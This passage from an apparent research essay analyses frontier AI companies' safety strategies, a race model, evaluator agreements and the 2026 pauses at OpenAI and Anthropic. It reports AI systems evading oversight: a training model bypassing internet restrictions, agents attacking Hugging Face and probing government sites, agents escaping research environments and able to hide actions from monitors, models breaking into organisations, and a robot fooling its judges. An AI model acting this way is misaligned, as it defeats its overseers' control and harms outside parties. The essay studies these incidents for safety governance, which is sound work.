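The table puts the same six questions to the three companies with the most developed plans.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable a system does it plan for? | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, and eventually superintelligence | AI that automates top research teams, plausibly from early 2027, with no guarantee of safety at that level | AI equal to the top 1 percent of skilled adults |
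| What would it do with an aligned system? | Release it gradually, and use it to monitor other AI and find alignment methods | Continue safety research and set an example for the industry | Use it to help people oversee other AI |
| How does it deal with rivals? | Seeks mandatory national rules, but may adjust its own if a rival is careless | Recommends rules for everyone, and promises to match its rivals' precautions if all of them are careful | Leaves the question outside its technical approach |
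| What would make it stop? | Dangerous capability without the required safeguards, or an unspecified shift in the balance of benefits and dangers | A missing safety argument, if it is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful; otherwise its own judgement | A missing safety case for a model at a critical level |
| Who decides? | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust | The company's governance bodies |
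| Who checks? | Outside experts and evaluators | Staff, outside testers, and independent reviewers in some cases | Mainly the company itself |

Developers' answers are most precise about their own models, which their frontier safety policies are meant to cover. METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying advanced models acceptable. Twelve companies had one when METR compared them, and GovAI notes that the policies have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's.

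A global strategy needs good release rules. But even if a company followed all of them and refused to release a dangerous model, a competitor could still release a worse one. The proposals that go beyond a company's own releases, such as Lehane's appeal to Congress and Anthropic's two new policy goals, are mostly requests for governments to act. That is a real strategy if governments respond in time, but the companies don't explain what they would do otherwise.

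### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, regularly grades AI developers. For its July 2025 AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, using public documents and questionnaire answers. No company scored above a D in existential safety, the category that covers how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

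The grade is a year and a half old, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their documents a great deal since. A company might also score badly because it keeps a good plan secret, as the commenter objected in 2022. The institute isn't neutral. Techkoll reports that it and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can build itself. A company also can't tell from a letter grade which part of its plan is missing. Still, the panel's judgement doesn't depend on an extreme view of the danger, since the companies themselves expect to build such systems soon.

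### What the documents leave open

If a company had an aligned AGI and a rival four months behind, these documents would give its manager some guidance on whether to release the AGI. None of them gives a rule for dividing the four months between aligning a successor, helping the rival and building defences, or for deciding when to give up on one of these and try another.

None of the companies sets a maximum chance of catastrophe that it would accept. Anthropic goes further than most by promising to assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify it, but without a limit agreed in advance, it could justify almost any level of risk. The companies' rules for stopping also include little about what happens afterwards, such as who would then be in the lead and what evidence would allow work to resume.

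Another gap is the handoff of AI research to AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both expect AI to take over much of this research, but neither has said what evidence would be enough to let people step back from checking it. Anthropic comes closest by recommending very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, because a misaligned system could have manipulated that evidence.

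OpenAI wants to keep people involved in what its agents do. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi expects competition to push people out wherever they slow the work down, so that humans gradually lose power without any system seizing it. Better alignment wouldn't prevent this, because the systems would be doing what their owners wanted. Zvi asks OpenAI what its plan is for that.

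## Why might a developer not adopt a workable strategy, or not carry it out?

The gaps in the companies' documents could mean that nobody has found a workable strategy, or that somebody has found one but can't say so publicly, for instance because it would alarm rivals. A company's leaders could also know of a workable strategy and reject it, or accept it and then fail to carry it out under pressure. In all four cases, outsiders see a company building more and more capable AI without a convincing plan.

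The remedy depends on why a developer doesn't adopt or carry out a workable strategy. More research helps if nobody has found such a strategy, but not if leaders have already rejected one. A company that intends to follow its strategy but fails under pressure may need clearer rules and better warning systems, or rivals who have to follow the same rules.

| What is wrong | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
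|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found a workable strategy | Outsiders who see a company's confidential plans find the same gaps as in the public ones | A confidential plan answers the critics' main objections |
| Someone has a strategy but can't say so publicly | The company briefs governments in confidence, or makes preparations that its public plan doesn't explain | Senior staff who have left and can speak freely know of no such plan |
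| Leaders know of a strategy and reject it | Internal papers record the proposal and the reasons for refusing it | The proposal never reached anyone with the power to adopt it |
| Leaders accept a strategy but fail to carry it out | The company breaks its own rules, or staff don't act on an alarm | The company keeps to its rules even when a rival is overtaking it |

Most of the evidence on this question is inside the companies, but some may come out in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". So far these are only allegations. Internal documents could show that leaders rejected precautions, or that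 they ordered them and nobody carried them out.

### A race between two teams

Competition can lead every company to take risks that it would avoid if it were alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe this with a mathematical model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. It has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
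- *µ* is the importance of capability. If it is low, a team can gain a lot by cutting precautions.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

In the model, the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its capability and *s* is its level of safety, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward rivals. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the level of safety that is best for itself, given what the others choose.

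Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. Both start at the same safety level *s*, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* to it, so it gains *εs*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε* ÷ 2. Cutting safety benefits a team as long as *s* is above one half. Both teams therefore end up at one half, with a 50 percent chance of disaster, although each could have chosen complete safety.

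The result changes if each team knows both teams' capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no higher than Δ ÷ *e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent risk of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose twice as much safety, and the risk falls to 60 percent.

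The next table gives the average risk of disaster when *µ* = 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

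Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the importance of capability *µ* = 4, the risk is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

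More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team knows its own, also knowing its rivals' can raise or lower the risk. In the table, sharing this information helps when enmity (*e*) is 0.5. But with two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities.

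This matters for a proposal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made on 30 November. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want companies to compare their models partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has begun to publish this figure for its own models, although Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) notes that it is commercially sensitive. From the figure alone, a rival might learn that it could overtake OpenAI by cutting a few precautions. But OpenAI wants to use the figure for common safety thresholds, and Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out such agreements. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest agreements, mergers and shared technology as ways out of the race, and warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

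### What the model leaves out

Unlike the teams in the model, real developers don't know exactly how much risk they are taking, so a company can be reckless while believing it is careful. The model also has a single race with one winner, while real companies release one system after another and can regain a lost lead. A two-week pause would therefore set a company back much less than it would in the model.

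Precautions may not always slow a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* pointed out that developers may have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work at all. Another suggestion was to add a government regulator to the model, which doesn't have one.

So the percentages aren't forecasts, but the model is useful for explaining how a company can want safety and still cut it, and why a lead as small as today's makes that more likely.

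### The dangerous valley

Alignment research can increase the danger from an AI system if it makes the system just well aligned enough for its developer to release. In *Safeguarding the safeguards* (2023), Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh call this the dangerous valley problem. A developer won't release a very badly aligned system, because the system would probably harm the developer too. A very well aligned system is safe for almost everyone, unless its developer misuses it. Between the two is a range in which release is worth the risk for the developer but not for society, because the developer would receive much of the profit but bear only a small part of the damage.

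Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would earn $20 billion by releasing a system and lose $200 billion if the system caused a large accident. The developer expects to gain from releasing it if the risk of an accident is below 10 percent. Society as a whole would gain $100 billion from the release but lose $20 trillion in an accident, so it should accept only a risk below 0.5 percent. If the risk is 20 percent, the developer doesn't release the system, and there is no accident. If alignment research then reduces the risk to 5 percent, the developer releases the system, and society's risk rises from zero to 5 percent.

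Competition makes developers less likely to hold back a dangerous system. A developer that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous system next month may conclude that holding back its own would cost it $20 billion without preventing an accident.

Guest and colleagues still think that alignment research is very valuable, and they propose ways to make the developer's decision more like society's. Governments could require a licence for risky systems and refuse it when the risk is too high. Developers could agree in advance to give away profits above some very high level. If such an agreement left the developer in the example with $4 billion, the developer would release the system only at a risk below 2 percent, which is better than 10 percent but still four times what society should accept.

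The same problem can arise before release. A sufficiently capable system may do damage during training or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so a company can enter the valley by continuing a training run, which release rules alone would not prevent.

### When leaders disagree about the danger

A leader may reject a drastic strategy because he thinks the danger doesn't justify it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the risk depends heavily on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In a passage that Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei adds that the right choices can make the risks very small. Zvi agrees that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

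A developer might know of a strategy and reject it, as Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, does with a halt to development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. If he is right, careful engineering and good laws are most of a workable strategy, and a halt of several decades would be a terrible waste. MIRI would say that he is wrong about the danger, and loyalty or courage among his staff would not settle that dispute.

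Views can change, though. In January, Amodei criticised people who had called for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them (*The Adolescence of Technology*, 2026). By September, he wanted developers to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since roughly the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). That is far from a halt, but it is a large change for eight months.

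Even if most leaders come to see the danger, the most optimistic one may decide the outcome. Suppose five companies can all build the same system, and their honest estimates of the risk range from 1 to 40 percent. The company that estimates 1 percent will probably build it first. Its estimate is also more likely than the others to be too low, because it is the lowest of the five.

### Telling real solutions from false ones

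A company can adopt a good strategy and still go wrong because its leaders believe a false report that the alignment work has succeeded. Guest and colleagues recall an early experiment in which a robot was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A manager who reads a summary of test results sees less of the system than those judges did, and so may be easier to fool.

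If real solutions are rare, many proposed solutions that pass even a careful review will be false. A model that passes its audits after many failures deserves suspicion for the same reason. Incentives inside a company may make this worse, because a team can let a product go out by declaring the problem solved, but delays everyone else if it asks for three more months.

Guest and colleagues also describe "safety-washing", in which a developer does work mainly to look safe. Sincere work can also mislead people if it removes the visible faults of a current system with a method that will fail on later ones. They suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't use the available methods on its early Bing chatbot, because the chatbot's strange behaviour alerted many people to the alignment problem without doing much harm. Few companies would choose such embarrassment as a strategy,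 but the example gives leaders a reason to ask whether a fix has removed a problem or only hidden it.

Outside evaluators can help because they have less reason to want a favourable answer. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangement with Apollo, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims:

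1. Training didn't reward models for working against their developers.
2. Strong tests don't provoke such behaviour.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

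On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Zvi welcomes OpenAI's programme but thinks it falls short of that promise. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still keep the promise. If the access stays limited, this will be a small example of a company publicly accepting a safety measure and then carrying out a weaker one.

### The political cost of a drastic plan

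A chief executive who thought the world needed a drastic plan would have reasons to keep quiet about it. Amodei writes that a backlash was inevitable after the calls for extreme action in 2023 and 2024. He also complains in his September essay that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture regulators for supporting much milder measures. A company that proposed a more radical plan could expect harsher criticism, and might lose investors or staff.

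How plausible a secret plan is depends on what it involves. A company that meant to disable its rivals would have to hide that intention, since Critch is probably right that it gives rivals a reason to hurry. A plan for a treaty can't stay secret for long, because its supporters have to persuade governments. Preparations to disable rivals would also be hard to hide in a company with thousands of employees, so the lack of any credible leak is weak evidence against such a plan.

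Adopting a workable strategy may be getting politically easier. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They asked the other leading developers to make the same commitment, and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Few people would have expected this from OpenAI a year earlier. But such a commitment is easy to keep until someone has to decide whether building a particular system would break it.

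### OpenAI's two pauses

Companies' actions in 2026 are better evidence than their written statements. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own rules. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety work.

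The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training bypassed the restrictions on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system triggered an alert, which a human reviewer acknowledged. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were confused about whether it should stop, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later.

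This looks like a failure to carry out a strategy the company had accepted. OpenAI had the alarm, the reviewer and the intention to stop, but no reliable way to do it. It has since built Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though somebody still has to decide to use it.

After the incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* mentions both events, and the company may well have paused because of both.

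The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, ending the second pause. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training. It also cut off the training environments for its most advanced models from the live internet, and that change remains in place.

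OpenAI decided by itself that it was ready to resume frontier AI training. Three days before the restart, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run, but called full safety cases an aspiration. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but as of 22 October, neither organisation had verified the fixes.

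By November, OpenAI had acknowledged that demanding stronger evidence of alignment throughout training would slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic also held back some work in the summer. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests. The pause was narrower than OpenAI's because it covered particular environments.

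Meta delayed the release of its Muse model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited safety and security concerns as the reason, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. A developer that delays a release loses sales but doesn't necessarily fall behind in research.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November covered training as well as release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It has also found and fixed over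 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

### Do the pauses show that companies will accept costs?

OpenAI's pauses did set it back, and Infobae reports that Altman and Brockman describe the competitive loss from the September one as real. A pause of 11 days is a little over a fifth of a seven-week lead, and a pause of two weeks is less than a third. The true loss may be smaller, because researchers can do other useful work while a training run is on hold. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop after its agents had attacked another company, including lawsuits and the risk of another attack. So these pauses mainly show that OpenAI reacts to incidents fairly quickly once it knows about them.

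There are two signs that OpenAI was responding to more than public embarrassment. One reason for the August pause was a forecast of what Astra might be able to do. And the Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the strongest evidence that a developer will make a sacrifice in advance. Six weeks is most of a typical lead, and Amodei calls it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that moving researchers away from capabilities work is also a sacrifice. But outsiders can't check when training would otherwise have begun, and the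 decision came after a year of incidents, including some with Anthropic's own models. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

Anthropic also hasn't committed to doing it again. Diario TI reports that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He thinks self-regulation is insufficient because one company that didn't comply could endanger everyone. Among other things, he wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. OpenAI also wants common standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act jointly and for governments to change developers' incentives.

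Under the race model, companies that want to be careful but fear their rivals would make requests like these. But a company with no intention of slowing down alone could make the same requests, and would risk little if it expected governments to refuse. A harder test would come if a rival released a clearly better model while Anthropic was still waiting. Amodei has said the delay could last longer than six weeks. If Anthropic extended it at that point because its new standard of security and alignment had not been met, it would be accepting a disadvantage that none of the earlier pauses imposed.
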